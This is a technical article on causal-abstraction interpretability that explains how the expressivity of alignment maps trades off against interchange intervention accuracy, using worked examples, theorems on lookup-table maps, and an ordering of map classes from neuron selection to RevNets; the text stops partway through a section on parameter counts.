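# Trade-off curves between alignment map expressivity and interchange intervention accuracy

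## What is an alignment map, and what does interchange intervention accuracy measure?

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. In one group of methods, researchers guess at a short algorithm the network might use to solve its task, then alter the network's internal activity and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The score from this test is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). It depends heavily on the alignment map, a function the researchers fit to determine which part of the network's activity represents each step of the algorithm. More flexible maps nearly always score higher, even on untrained networks, so a single IIA figure is hard to interpret. A trade-off curve instead gives IIA for a series of map classes, from rigid to flexible.

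### The task, the algorithm and the network

In the hierarchical equality task, the input is four objects and the answer is the value of $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$, which is True if both pairs match or if neither does. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, but (A, B, C, C) is False. Psychologists devised the task to study relational reasoning in animals and children. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced it as a test of alignment maps in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, and it is still the standard small example.

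In this setting, an algorithm is a small causal graph in which each node computes its value by a fixed rule from the nodes that point to it. The algorithm used below has four input nodes, one inner node $L$ that stores whether $x_1 = x_2$, and an output node that compares $L$ with whether $x_3 = x_4$. Other graphs also solve the task. One copies $x_1$ into its inner node and does all the comparing in the output node. The two graphs give the same answer on every input, so a network's answers alone can't show which one it implements. Their answers can differ only when someone changes the inner node's value.

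A neural network computes its answer through a series of layers, each of which turns one vector of numbers into another. The vector at a given layer is the hidden state there. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, built a network for the equality task by hand, small enough to follow on paper, and a network of that design will serve here. Each object is a 0 or a 1. The first layer holds four numbers:

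$$h = \big(\max(0, x_1 - x_2),\ \max(0, x_2 - x_1),\ \max(0, x_3 - x_4),\ \max(0, x_4 - x_3)\big)$$

The first two add up to $a = |x_1 - x_2|$, which is zero exactly when the left pair matches, and the last two add up to $b = |x_3 - x_4|$. The remaining layers take only these two sums as input and compute $y = \max(0,\ |a - b| - 0.99(a + b))$. The answer is True when $y$ is zero. If one pair matches and the other does not, $y$ is 0.01 and the answer is False.

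### One swap, in the algorithm and in the network

An interchange intervention needs two inputs. The experimenter alters the run on the base input, and the source input supplies the new value. For example, only the right pair matches in the base (1, 0, 1, 1), and only the left pair matches in the source (1, 1, 0, 1). The correct answer for both inputs is False.

To do the swap in the algorithm, we run the source and read off $L$, which is True. We then run the base, but overwrite its $L$ with True. The right pair of the base matches, so the output node now compares True with True and gives True. Neither input gives True on its own, so a network fails the test if it ignores the swap or merely repeats the source's answer.

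The same operation on the network requires a decision about where $L$ is. In this network the first two neurons of the hidden state carry it between them, and exchanging both would do. Suppose, though, that $L$ may have only one coordinate. No single neuron is enough, since the first is active when $x_1$ is larger and the second when $x_2$ is larger. An alignment map gets round this by describing the hidden state in new coordinates. Here a rotation of the first two axes by 45° works:

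$$z_1 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{h_2 - h_1}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_3 = h_3, \qquad z_4 = h_4$$

Now $z_1$ is zero when the left pair matches and about 0.71 when it does not, whichever object is larger. The map assigns $z_1$ to $L$, so the intervention size (the number of coordinates per variable) is 1. To make the swap, we apply the map to both hidden states, replace the base's $z_1$ with the source's, invert the map, and run the remaining layers on the result.

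| Run | Hidden state $h$ | New coordinates $z$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0) | False |
| Source (1, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | False |
| Base after the swap | (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) | (0, −0.71, 0, 0) | True |

After the swap, the first two neurons add up to zero, so the later layers compute what they would for a matching left pair, and the network outputs True, as the algorithm predicted.

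Two details of the table matter more in larger networks. The first is that $z_2$ keeps its value from the base. This coordinate records which of the two objects is larger, and the later layers don't use it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such leftover activity the behavioral null-space and reserves a block of coordinates for it. The second detail is the −0.5. This layer never outputs a negative number, so the intervention has put the network into a state that no input can produce, but the test still counts the result as a success.

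### The score

IIA is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer equals the algorithm's. For $N$ pairs of a base $b_n$ and a source $s_n$,

$$\mathrm{IIA}(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\,\hat y_\phi(b_n, s_n) = f_A\big(b_n;\ L \leftarrow L(s_n)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the alignment map, and $\hat y_\phi(b_n, s_n)$ is the network's most probable answer after the swap. $f_A(b_n; L \leftarrow L(s_n))$ is the algorithm's answer on the base with $L$ overwritten by its value on the source. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If the algorithm has several inner variables, each variable under intervention needs its own source, but the formula stays the same.

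The small network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 ordered pairs of base and source. With the 45° rotation, all 256 swaps succeed and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1. Without the rotation, swapping only the first neuron succeeds on 176 pairs, for an IIA of 0.6875, and no other single neuron does better.

Is 0.6875 a good score? Consider what happens if the swap does nothing at all. The network then gives its usual answer to the base, and this agrees with the algorithm's prediction whenever base and source happen to have the same value of $L$. If the left pair matches with probability $p$, independently in base and source, that happens with probability

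$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This is the no-change score. When 0s and 1s are drawn at random, $p$ is one half and the no-change score is 0.5. In this balanced case, the score is the same for any network, trained or not, because the source's $L$ is effectively a fair coin flip, and an answer that carries no information about $L$ will match a prediction that depends on it half the time. Assigning all four coordinates to $L$ would also score 0.5, because the swap would copy the source's answer, which is right only when the two right-hand pairs agree, and they agree half the time.

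The single neuron's accuracy of 0.6875 is three eighths of the way from 0.5, the score for a swap that does nothing, to a perfect score of 1. The result looks weaker still when the 256 pairs are split by whether the swap should change the answer. Swapping the neuron gives the correct answer on only 64 of the 128 pairs where the answer should change. It gives the correct answer on 112 of the 128 pairs where the answer should stay the same, and a wrong one on the other 16.

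The no-change score depends on the data. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the task with three shapes. If an experimenter drew those shapes uniformly, pairs would match a third of the time and the no-change score would be 5/9, or about 0.56. At $p = 0.9$ it would be 0.82. Experiments on trained networks usually represent each object by a vector of real numbers, and two such vectors drawn independently almost never match. A test set made that way would have a no-change score close to 1, so an IIA of 0.99 on it would be uninformative. Experimenters therefore have to include matching pairs deliberately. Geiger, Wu and colleagues balanced their datasets between True and False, so always giving the same answer scores 0.5. That balance alone does not determine the no-change score, which depends on how often base and source differ in $L$.

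### How distributed alignment search finds the map

The 45° rotation was easy to find because the weights were readable, but a trained network's weights are not, and searching over groups of neurons quickly becomes impractical. For one 32-neuron layer, Geiger, Wu and colleagues estimated that trying every group of 16 neurons would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years. Their alternative, distributed alignment search (DAS), took 502 seconds.

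DAS treats the map as something to train. Before it starts, the experimenter chooses a layer and fixes the partition, meaning which coordinates of $z$ will belong to which variable. Each training example is then a base, a source and the answer that the algorithm gives after the swap, $y^*$. The procedure performs the swap in the network through the current map, looks at the probability that the network gives to $y^*$, and adjusts the map by gradient descent to raise it. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy

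$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{n} \log p_\phi\big(y^*_n \mid b_n, s_n\big)$$

The search changes only $\phi$, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. For the equality task, Geiger, Wu and colleagues used 640,000 training examples per algorithm, ran each search from three random starting points and kept the best result.

A fixed partition restricts the alignment map very little when the map can be any rotation. If $L$ is assigned the first two coordinates, for example, the map can rotate any two-dimensional plane onto them. The experimenter still has to choose the intervention size. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains separately for each size and selects the best result. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a variant that learns the size along with the rotation, using a soft mask over the coordinates.

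DAS fits the map to the algorithm's answers, so IIA after DAS is the accuracy of a fitted model made up of the frozen network and the map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, therefore compute it on examples not used in training. A high score shows that some map in the class steers the network as the algorithm requires, but IIA does not measure how much of the steering comes from the map.

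### What a perfect score would establish

The theory behind the test is causal abstraction. It gives a condition under which a simple causal model counts as a faithful simplification of a complicated one. Roughly, it should make no difference whether one intervenes on the network and then translates the resulting state into the algorithm's terms, or first translates the intervention and then runs the algorithm. In symbols,

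$$\tau(\mathcal{N}_i) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega(i)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the state of the network under intervention $i$, $\tau$ translates network states into settings of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates interventions. The equation must hold for every intervention that $\omega$ covers. Agreement on ordinary inputs is only the special case in which nobody intervenes on anything inside.

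The strict form, constructive abstraction, requires dividing the network's neurons into non-overlapping groups: one for each variable of the algorithm and one for neurons not used in the translation. A rule must determine each variable's value from its own group. The hand-built network meets this requirement. Its first two neurons form the group for $L$, and $L$ is True when they are equal.

Distributed abstraction applies the same condition to new coordinates instead of neurons. For each layer, there must be an invertible function $\phi$ that maps the hidden state to coordinates that divide into groups of this kind. The function must be invertible because the experimenter has to convert the new coordinates back to an ordinary hidden state before the later layers can run, and because a map that lost information would damage the rest of the computation.

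IIA tests less than the full definition. Interchange interventions insert only values that some input produces, and Sutter and colleagues call the corresponding relation input-restricted. The score also compares only final answers, not intermediate values. Within those limits, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) takes a perfect IIA on all variables to mean that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. In a graded version of the theory for lower scores, an IIA of 0.9 means that the algorithm's answer matches the network's for nine interventions in ten on average.

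Nothing in the definition of distributed abstraction limits $\phi$ beyond its being invertible. In practice every experiment does limit it, by choosing a map class $\mathcal{V}$ and searching only there. The finding is then always relative to $\mathcal{V}$: some map in this class makes the network behave like the algorithm. Enlarging the class weakens the claim, because there are more ways for it to come true. It also cannot lower the best attainable score, since every map in the smaller class is still available:

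$$\mathcal{V} \subseteq \mathcal{V}' \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{\phi \in \mathcal{V}} \mathrm{IIA}(\phi) \;\le\; \max_{\phi \in \mathcal{V}'} \mathrm{IIA}(\phi)$$

The small network gives two points on such a curve. With one coordinate for $L$, the class containing only the identity map reaches an accuracy of 0.6875, and the class of rotations reaches 1. A trained map may fall short of the maximum for its class, so measured curves can dip. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the class is unrestricted, any algorithm for the task fits any network that solves it.

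### Why rotations became the usual choice

Each map class assumes something about how networks store information. Using the neurons as they are assumes that each variable has its own neurons. A long record of evidence counts against this, since single neurons often help represent several concepts. The linear representation hypothesis makes a weaker assumption, that a network encodes each concept in a linear subspace of its hidden state (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent), which may lie at any angle to the neurons. If so, a rotation can always align the relevant subspace with a chosen set of coordinates, and no more flexible map is needed.

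Geiger, Wu and colleagues showed why the choice of axes matters, using a network of two hidden neurons that computes "p and q". Its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20°, so each neuron holds a mixture of the two. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). If the first neuron represented p, replacing its base value with its source value would make the network answer True. Instead, the output is about −0.26, which counts as False. Rotating the hidden state back by 20° before making the same swap gives 0.08, which counts as True. The first swap failed because of an arbitrary choice of axes, not because of what the network computes.

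Rotations were also convenient. A rotation is trivial to invert and easy to train with standard software, and it preserves lengths and angles, so the map cannot amplify a weak signal. Geiger, Wu and colleagues acknowledged that a variable might lie on a curved surface inside the hidden state, in which case a non-linear invertible map would suit it better. They left such maps aside because they considered them hard to compute and, given how much of a network is linear, probably unnecessary. Another argument for linear maps is that if a variable can be read off linearly, later layers can presumably use it too.

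The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues thought it too restrictive to build into the theory, and pointed to small recurrent networks that store sequences in layered "onion" representations, which no rotation can separate. But Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case where a pretrained large language model holds a causal variable in non-linear form. *Parasite Features* (2026) cites a growing list of work on representations that may not fit the hypothesis, and recommends more expressive maps where simple ones fail, provided that researchers check what those maps have found. A low score under rotations may therefore mean that the network does not implement the algorithm, or that it implements it in a form that rotations cannot isolate. Trying a richer class of maps cannot reliably tell researchers which is true, because richer classes also raise the score on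 networks that do not implement the algorithm.

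## Why is one accuracy score not enough?

Sutter and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if the map class is unrestricted and five assumptions hold, any algorithm for a task is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of any network that solves the task. For every such algorithm, there is a map under which all interchange interventions succeed, giving an IIA of 1, even if the algorithm bears no relation to how the network works.

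### A lookup table that passes the test

A network small enough to list in full shows how this can happen. The input is two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the task is to output $x_1$. The hidden state is $(x_1, x_2)$, and the network ignores $x_2$, answering 1 if the first number is above one half and 0 otherwise.

The algorithm's inner node $V$ is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Its output node returns $x_2$, flipped if $V$ is 1. This equals $x_1$ on all four inputs, so the algorithm solves the task, but nothing in the network compares the two bits.

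There are 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs. If $V$ is aligned with one coordinate, swapping either neuron gives the algorithm's answer on 8 pairs, so the IIA is 0.5, the same as with no swap. Rotating by 30° before the swap raises this to 10 pairs (0.625), and no rotation does better.

Now consider a map that gives each hidden state a serial number and writes it in both coordinates:

$$(0,0)\to(2,2), \quad (0,1)\to(3,3), \quad (1,0)\to(4,4), \quad (1,1)\to(5,5)$$

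Any four different numbers would work. The map assigns the first coordinate to $V$, so a swap puts the source's number first and leaves the base's number second. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), the result is (4, 3). No input produces that combination, so we can choose which hidden state it maps to. The algorithm's output here must be 0, because $V$ is 1 in the source and flipping the base's $x_2$ gives 0. We therefore map (4, 3) to a hidden state for which the network outputs 0, such as (−10, 43). The 43 only keeps the entries distinct.

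Filling in the other combinations the same way gives the full table. Each cell shows the hidden state after the swap, followed by the network's answer.

| Base | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0): 0 | (10, 32): 1 | (10, 42): 1 | (−10, 52): 0 |
| (0, 1) | (10, 23): 1 | (0, 1): 0 | (−10, 43): 0 | (10, 53): 1 |
| (1, 0) | (−10, 24): 0 | (10, 34): 1 | (1, 0): 1 | (−10, 54): 0 |
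| (1, 1) | (10, 25): 1 | (−10, 35): 0 | (−10, 45): 0 | (1, 1): 1 |

The map becomes invertible on the whole plane if it also sends the 16 pairs of serial numbers back to the 16 hidden states and leaves every other point where it is. All 16 swaps then succeed and IIA is 1, because we worked out the algorithm's answers ourselves and stored them in the map. The network's output still depends only on whether its first number is above one half.

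### The general argument

The proof builds the same kind of table for larger networks. It is easiest to follow when the algorithm has a single inner variable $V$, placed at one layer.

1. No two inputs produce the same hidden state, so the hidden state identifies the input. It therefore also fixes the value of every node in the algorithm.
2. The inputs are countable, which means that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, perhaps without end. The real numbers are uncountable: there are too many to number. The map can therefore give each hidden state a real number of its own in every coordinate, so that any single coordinate identifies the input.
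3. A swap combines the source's value of $V$'s coordinate with the base's values of the others. Each recombination corresponds to a pair of inputs, so the recombinations are countable too. Since each one identifies both base and source, it fixes the answer that the algorithm requires.
4. Uncountably many hidden states yield each answer. By assumption at least one state does, and because the network's output probabilities vary continuously, every state close enough to it gives the same answer. Setting aside the countably many states that inputs produce still leaves uncountably many.
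5. There is therefore a spare hidden state for every recombination. The inverse of the map sends each recombination to a spare state that gives the required answer, and the rest of the space can be paired off so that the map is invertible everywhere.

If the algorithm has variables in several layers, Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction for each layer. The coordinates not assigned to any variable in that layer carry forward the values of all earlier nodes.

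The definition of abstraction also requires that the coordinates assigned to a variable determine its value, but this does not rule out such tricks. The lookup table meets the requirement, since a 3 or a 4 in the first coordinate means that the bits differ. That coordinate also determines every other function of the input. *Parasite Features* takes the requirement to be met in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, because transformers represent different inputs differently.

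### How plausible are the assumptions?

For language and images, the mildest assumption is that the inputs are countable. A prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, and a digital image has finitely many pixels with finitely many values each. The equality task as Sutter and colleagues ran it violates this assumption, because each object is a vector of four real numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. This probably matters little in practice, because computers store numbers to finite precision and so can represent only finitely many inputs. There are then only finitely many hidden states too, but a test uses a limited set of pairs, and the construction only needs enough spare hidden states to cover them.

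The second assumption is that every layer is injective, meaning that it never merges two different inputs into one hidden state. The hand-built equality network from the previous section violates this assumption. Its first two neurons are both zero whether the left pair is (0, 0) or (1, 1), and its 16 inputs produce only 9 hidden states. A flexible map can exploit information that the network never uses, but only if the hidden state still contains it. Here the hidden state often doesn't determine $x_1$, so the algorithm that copies $x_1$ into its inner node can't exceed an IIA of 0.625 under any map.

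Language models appear to discard very little in this sense. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random initial weights almost surely give different inputs different hidden states. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability one, different prompts still lead to different hidden states at the last token after any finite number of gradient descent steps. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same hidden state. The proof does not cover quantised models, which store numbers in coarser steps, or activation functions with a kink, such as $\max(0, x)$. For the small trained network in the equality experiments, Sutter and colleagues have only empirical evidence. They checked 1,280,000 random inputs, repeated this with ten random seeds, and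 found no two identical hidden states.

Third, every answer must be reachable from every layer, meaning that some hidden state at that layer makes it the network's clear first choice. This can be any vector, even one that no input produces. A network that solves a task with two answers meets this condition almost automatically, since it already gives both. It is less obvious that a language model with a large vocabulary meets it, because some tokens may never be the most probable if the hidden state has too few dimensions, a problem known as the softmax bottleneck. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that such tokens are rare in practice.

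Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, give further evidence that transformers satisfy Theorem 1's assumption. They proved that a block which normalises its input, computes a correction and adds it to the original input can produce any output vector. Normalisation keeps the correction bounded, so a suitable input can always offset it. GPT-style transformers consist of such blocks. The result doesn't carry over to every architecture, since plain two-layer networks with common activation functions lack this property for many choices of weights. However, Theorem 1 requires only that the model can rank each answer first, which is a much weaker condition than being able to produce every vector.

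The fourth assumption is that the network has a neuron for each node of the algorithm, in layers that follow the order of the algorithm's steps, and at least one spare neuron in each layer. The two-bit example barely meets this, with one coordinate for $V$ and one spare. Large networks have far more neurons than they need for the short algorithms that researchers usually test.

Finally, the network must solve the task, but this matters almost only for pairs where base and source are the same input. A swap then changes nothing, so the network's ordinary answer has to be right. Suppose the two-bit network gave the wrong answer on every input. A new lookup table could still make all 12 pairs with different inputs come out right, and would fail only on the 4 pairs where base and source are the same. With many possible inputs, such pairs are rare in a random test set, so a network that cannot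 do the task could still score close to 1. Experiments on untrained networks have found very high scores.

### What follows for a trade-off curve

Under these assumptions, the best attainable IIA at the right-hand end of the curve is 1 for every algorithm, so it cannot be used to distinguish between algorithms. Any information about which algorithm the network implements has to come from the scores that less expressive classes of alignment maps reach.

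The two-bit network illustrates this. The table gives the best attainable IIA for the detour algorithm and for a direct algorithm, whose inner node stores $x_1$ and whose output node repeats it. In both cases, the inner node has one coordinate.

| Map class | Direct algorithm | Detour algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (neurons as they are) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rotations | 1 | 0.625 |
| Invertible linear maps | 1 | 0.75 |
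| All invertible maps | 1 | 1 |

Invertible linear maps can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it. The best one for the detour algorithm uses $z_1 = h_1 + h_2$ and $z_2 = h_2$. The sum is only a rough measure of whether the bits differ, and it gives the right answer on 12 of the 16 pairs.

Someone who reported only the last row would conclude that the network implements both algorithms equally well. The second row shows a difference, but on its own it doesn't show how much of that difference depends on the choice of rotations. Two teams could correctly report IIAs of 0.625 and 1 for the same network and algorithm. Even when the map class is stated, a single IIA is only one point on the trade-off curve, and readers can't infer the curve's shape from it.

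### A map can exist without being learnable

Theorem 1 proves that a perfect map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it, that a map of practical size can represent it, or that a map fitted to some examples will work on others. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, since it relies on perfect information about both the hidden states and the network. The two-bit lookup table has the same weakness. If one of its 12 invented entries were missing, it could not be worked out from the others.

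In one of their own experiments, the measurements do not match the theorem. On the equality task, they tested the algorithm that copies $x_1$ into its inner node, using a reversible residual network (RevNet) as the map. A RevNet is a neural network that is invertible by construction and can represent many non-linear functions, yet IIA stayed near 0.5. With 1,280,000 training examples, the score did not exceed 0.55 even on the training examples, so the problem was not simply a failure to generalise. With only 1,000 training examples, the map scored more than 0.99 on them, apparently because the RevNet could memorise a set that small but not the larger one.

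The distances between hidden states suggest why. The network's third layer still mapped all sampled inputs to different hidden states, so information about $x_1$ had not disappeared. But the closest hidden states that agreed on both equalities were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest ones that disagreed were about 0.015 apart, roughly 45 times as far. For the raw inputs, this ratio was about two. Training had pushed together inputs that are equivalent for the task. To recover $x_1$, a map would have to magnify the tiny differences between their hidden states. The map in the proof can do this because it can be as irregular as necessary, but a RevNet of fixed size can distort space only to a limited degree.

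A real search covers a limited class of maps with limited data, so its score can fall short of 1 even when a perfect map exists. The shortfall may reflect something about the network, but it may equally reflect a map that was too small or a search that went badly. The theorem also doesn't account for every high score. Sutter and colleagues found that many of their trained maps also worked on unseen examples, which a lookup table would not do, and they left open why. A flexible map can pass by memorising, which held-out tests can expose. It might also learn a general rule for computing the algorithm's variable from the input, even though the network itself never computes that variable.

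### The dilemma

Allowing only rotations rules out lookup tables, but it can also miss variables that the network represents. For example, a layer's hidden states might lie on two rings around the same centre, with the inner ring meaning True and the outer ring False, and later layers might respond only to the distance from the centre. No rotation turns that distance into a coordinate, so swapping a rotated coordinate would often give wrong answers even though the network represents the variable. Polar coordinates, which describe a point by its distance from the centre and its angle, would isolate the variable.

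Allowing such maps brings back the original problem, because a class broad enough to cover every possible non-linear encoding also contains lookup tables. A score of 1 does not show which kind of map the search has found. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear class may miss what the network encodes, an unrestricted class makes the test trivial, and there is no established principle for choosing a class between them. *Parasite Features* describes the same tension as a trade-off between expressivity and identifiability, the ability to tell from the results which algorithm the network implements.

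A similar dispute arose over probes, small models that researchers train to read a variable from the hidden state. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable itself instead of revealing that the network encodes it. Interventions seemed to avoid this problem because they test whether changing the hidden state also changes the network's behaviour. Theorem 1 shows that interventions alone do not avoid it, because a sufficiently flexible map can learn what to write into the network as well as what to read from it. Neuroscientists often use linear regression to relate brain activity to computational models, and they also disagree about how flexible the map should be. Geiger and colleagues cite some who consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others who consider them needlessly restrictive.

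Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the map class case by case. Researchers with independent reasons to expect a linear encoding may restrict the map to linear functions. Others may have to examine how accuracy changes with the map's complexity.

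## How can alignment maps be ordered from simple to rich?

The natural way to order map classes is by containment, where a class is at least as rich as any class it contains. The classes in use almost form a chain in which each contains the one before, but one of these containments fails. The number of coordinates per variable also affects interchange intervention accuracy, independently of the class.

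### The map classes

Suppose the hidden state $h$ has $d$ coordinates and the experimenter assigns $k$ of them to a variable. The simplest class contains only the identity map, $\phi(h) = h$, so the experimenter chooses only which $k$ neurons to assign. In a layer of 16 neurons, there are 16 ways to pick one and 12,870 ways to pick eight. Sutter and colleagues search greedily, adding one neuron at a time for each variable and choosing neurons that lower the DAS loss. This is fast, but it can miss neurons that are useful only in combination.

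Rotations have the form

$$\phi(h) = Wh, \qquad W^\top W = I,$$

with $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters, or 120 when $d = 16$. The condition also admits reflections, and common DAS software does use them. They add no power, because a reflection is a rotation with the sign of one coordinate flipped, and flipping a sign in both runs doesn't change the swap.

Invertible linear maps drop the condition on lengths and angles: $\phi(h) = Ah$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix, with $d^2$ parameters. To see what this adds, write out a swap of one coordinate. Let $r$ be the first row of $A$ and $w$ the first column of $A^{-1}$, so that $r \cdot w = 1$. The hidden state after the swap is

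$$h' = h_b + w\,\big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big),$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the hidden states of the base and the source. The swap measures how far the source differs from the base along $r$, then moves the base along $w$. With a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same unit vector. A general linear map can measure along one direction and move along another, and if the two are nearly perpendicular it can turn a small difference into a large movement.

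In the two-bit network from the previous section, the best linear map for the detour algorithm used $z_1 = h_1 + h_2$ and $z_2 = h_2$, which gives $r = (1, 1)$ and $w = (1, 0)$. The swap compares the sums of the two neurons but changes only the first neuron, which determines the network's answer. No rotation can do this, which is why the best score rose from 0.625 to 0.75.

*Parasite Features* uses a class in between, a rotation followed by a small invertible matrix $L$ that acts on the first $i$ coordinates:

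$$\phi(h) = (L \oplus I_{d-i})\,Wh$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that $L$ acts on the first $i$ coordinates and the identity leaves the rest unchanged. With $i = 1$, the matrix only rescales a coordinate, which has no effect on a swap. With $i = d$, the class contains every invertible linear map. The experiments use $i = 2$ and swap the first coordinate. The paper calls this class only marginally more expressive than rotations, but it is enough to produce spurious successes.

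This step adds only four parameters, the entries of $L$, but when the intervention size is 1, the resulting class produces exactly the same swaps as the class of all invertible linear maps. The two classes therefore have the same best attainable IIA. This is because the vectors $r$ and $w$ always lie in a common plane. A rotation can bring that plane onto the first two coordinates, and a 2×2 matrix can then set $r$ and $w$ to any permitted values. By the same argument, $i = 2k$ is enough for $k$ coordinates.

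The non-linear maps are RevNets. Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, designed them to save memory when training image classifiers. Because each layer's activations can be recomputed from the next layer's, there is no need to store them. A RevNet is a stack of blocks. Each block splits its input into two halves, $u$ and $v$, and computes

$$u' = u + F(v), \qquad v' = v + G(u')$$

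where $F$ and $G$ are small neural networks. To invert the block, we undo the steps in reverse order:

$$v = v' - G(u'), \qquad u = u' - F(v)$$

Neither $F$ nor $G$ has to be invertible, because we already have $u'$ when we need $G(u')$, and we have recovered $v$ by the time we need $F(v)$. For example, let $F(t) = t^2$ and $G(t) = 3t$. The input $(1, 2)$ gives $u' = 1 + 4 = 5$ and $v' = 2 + 15 = 17$. Going back, $v = 17 - 15 = 2$ and $u = 5 - 4 = 1$.

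A RevNet's depth (the number of blocks) and width (the hidden size of $F$ and $G$) control its expressivity. Sutter and colleagues used ten blocks of width 16 for their main results on the equality task, and up to eight blocks of width 64 on language models.

### Which classes contain which

Choosing neurons means reordering the coordinates, and a reordering is a rotation, up to a sign. The class of rotations therefore includes neuron selection, and the linear classes include rotations. A RevNet block in which $F$ and $G$ are zero leaves its input unchanged, so a deeper RevNet contains a shallower one of the same width. A wider RevNet contains a narrower one of the same depth because it can leave the extra hidden units unused. Generally, neither a deep, narrow RevNet nor a shallow, wide one contains the other, so a curve should vary depth and width separately or show a grid.

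Shallow RevNets do not contain all rotations. In a single block, $u' = u + F(v)$, so each coordinate of $u$ enters $u'$ with a weight of one. The rows of a rotation matrix have length one, so if the block is a rotation, $v$ cannot contribute to $u'$. The identity is therefore the only rotation that a one-block RevNet contains.

However, IIA depends only on the swaps, and two different maps can produce the same swap. In two dimensions, a block with $F(t) = at$ and $G(t) = -at/(1+a^2)$ makes the same swap as a rotation by the angle whose tangent is $a$. In larger layers, a single block can match the swaps of few rotations. If a variable has one coordinate, the match is possible only when the swapped direction involves at most one neuron from one of the two halves, and most directions in a 16-neuron layer involve several neurons from both.

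Sutter and colleagues' formula applies the RevNet directly to the hidden state. One-block RevNets therefore don't include every rotation, so the best attainable IIA can fall when moving from rotations to a one-block RevNet, even if training is perfect. With enough blocks, RevNets include every rotation, provided that $F$ and $G$ can represent linear functions. RevNets can only represent maps that preserve volume, a limit that Gomez and colleagues note for the type of block on which they modelled theirs. For example, no RevNet can double every coordinate. This limit doesn't lower the best attainable IIA relative to linear maps, because rescaling a coordinate in both runs leaves the swap unchanged.

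A simple repair is to put a trainable rotation before the first block:

$$\phi(h) = \mathrm{RevNet}(Wh)$$

Setting $F$ and $G$ to zero now gives back any rotation. Replacing $W$ with a trainable invertible linear map would complete the chain from selected neurons to deep RevNets.

If each class of maps contains the one before it, the best attainable IIA cannot fall as the classes get richer. A measured curve still can, because it plots a trained map's score on new data. Training may miss the best map in the class, or the map may overfit the training pairs. Reporting IIA on the training pairs as well helps to tell these apart, since only overfitting leaves a high score there.

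### Intervention size as a second axis

The hand-built equality network from the first section has four neurons in its hidden layer. The table gives the best attainable IIA for its left-equality variable at each intervention size.

| Coordinates assigned to $L$ | Selected neurons | Rotations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no swap) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.6875 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6875 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

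At size 1, rotations appear to be essential. At size 2 they add nothing, because an intervention can replace both neurons that carry $L$ at once. For the same network and algorithm, the curve would therefore be flat if selected neurons were given two coordinates and rotations one, but steep if both classes were given one.

The table also shows that larger interventions aren't richer versions of smaller ones. Swapping too few coordinates leaves part of the base's value in place, while swapping too many also transfers information about other variables. Swapping all of them copies the source's answer. Map classes are nested at a fixed intervention size, but nesting isn't guaranteed across sizes.

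If the map is completely unrestricted, intervention size hardly matters as long as at least one coordinate stays unassigned, because the construction behind Theorem 1 lets a single coordinate identify the whole input. Trained RevNets are far from that limit. Sutter and colleagues varied width and intervention size together, using one-block RevNets on the trained equality network, and mean IIA improved with both. A gain that seems to come from a richer map could therefore come from a larger intervention.

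One solution is to hold the size constant along the curve. Sutter and colleagues did this for language models by always assigning half of the hidden dimensions to the variable. Showing a grid of sizes and classes gives more information but takes many more training runs. A third option is to report the best size for each class, but then every class needs the same candidate sizes, and the best size should be chosen using data kept apart from the final test. If an algorithm has two variables, the size of one also limits the size of the other, since eight coordinates each would use up a 16-neuron layer.

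### Why counting parameters is misleading

A class of alignment maps can have many parameters that don't affect the intervention. If the map is a rotation, rotating the $k$ coordinates assigned to a variable among themselves doesn't change the swap, and neither does rotating the unassigned ones. Only the choice of subspace matters, and specifying it takes $k(d-k)$ parameters, where $d$ is the number of neurons in the layer. Invertible linear maps take $2k(d-k)$, because the directions used to read the variable can differ from the directions along which the swap changes the activations. The table shows the counts for a 16-neuron layer and one variable with one coordinate.

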